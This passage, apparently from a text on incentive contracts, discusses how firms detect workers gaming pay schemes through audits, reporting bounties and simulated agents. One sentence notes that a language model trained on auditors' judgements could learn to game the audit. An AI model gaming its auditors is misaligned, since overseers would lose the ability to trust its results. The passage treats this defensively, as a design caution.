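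Audits, which measure what the principal values separately from what she pays for, have better evidence behind them than the other safeguards. Separate exams raised doubts about the Kenyan prize scheme, as earnings records did about the American income experiments. A longer test with the original measure would not have raised these doubts.

Random checks find common exploits easily. If every worker pads seven of 108 units, checking 50 units has an over 96% chance of finding at least one false unit. If only one worker in 100 does it, the firm would need to check about 35% of a week's output for a 95% chance. Looking for unusual patterns can take less work. In Atlanta, extraordinary rises and falls in school test scores led to an investigation, which found cheating in 44 of 56 schools.

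Some audits are slow because returns or defaults take months to appear, and the firm has to decide whether to extend the contract before it has the results. If the firm changes its checks often, workers will find it harder to learn what auditors look for, but results will also be harder to compare over time. The firm could keep one measure fixed for comparison and vary the rest. It should be careful about paying for good audit results, because workers would then have a reason to game the audit too. The same caution applies to training a language model on its auditors' judgements, since the model could learn to game the audit.

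### Paying for reports

Workers often find an exploit before the firm does, so the firm could pay the first person who reports it. In the padding example, seven false units earn a worker 15.40 a week, or about 800 a year. A reward of 1,000 would be more than he could earn from a year of padding, and the firm would lose more than that in a day if all 5,000 workers padded. Paying only for the first report would also give workers a reason to report quickly.

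This argument rests on reasoning about incentives. A worker might use the exploit for months before reporting it, or exaggerate a harmless fault to collect the reward. The scheme adds little delay, but it could fail if the firm revises the contract after every report. Workers who expect a report to lower everyone's piece rate will keep quiet, and their colleagues may pressure them to. The firm would do better to promise to close the loophole without cutting the rate for honest work.

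### Training simulated agents first

A team can also train simulated agents on a proposed contract until their behaviour settles. This takes much less time than a year-long trial, and the team can revise the contract as often as it likes because each run can start with agents that have no memory of earlier versions.

The evidence on testing contracts with simulated agents is mixed. In the AI Economist project, a tax schedule developed with simulated workers also did fairly well with people, but simulations of bidders under the same auction rules have produced conflicting results. Simulation is more convincing for finding exploits than for forecasting how soon or how often people will use them. If a simulated agent learns to earn more by alternating between high and low incomes, the designer can check the real contract for the same weakness.

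The long plateaus in training also make it hard to tell whether behaviour has settled. Repeating the training with different random seeds and algorithms reduces the risk of stopping too early. The team can also start with some agents that are already likely to use a known exploit, to see whether training makes them use it more. Even then, a run without exploits doesn't rule out a trick that the designers didn't think to include in the simulation.
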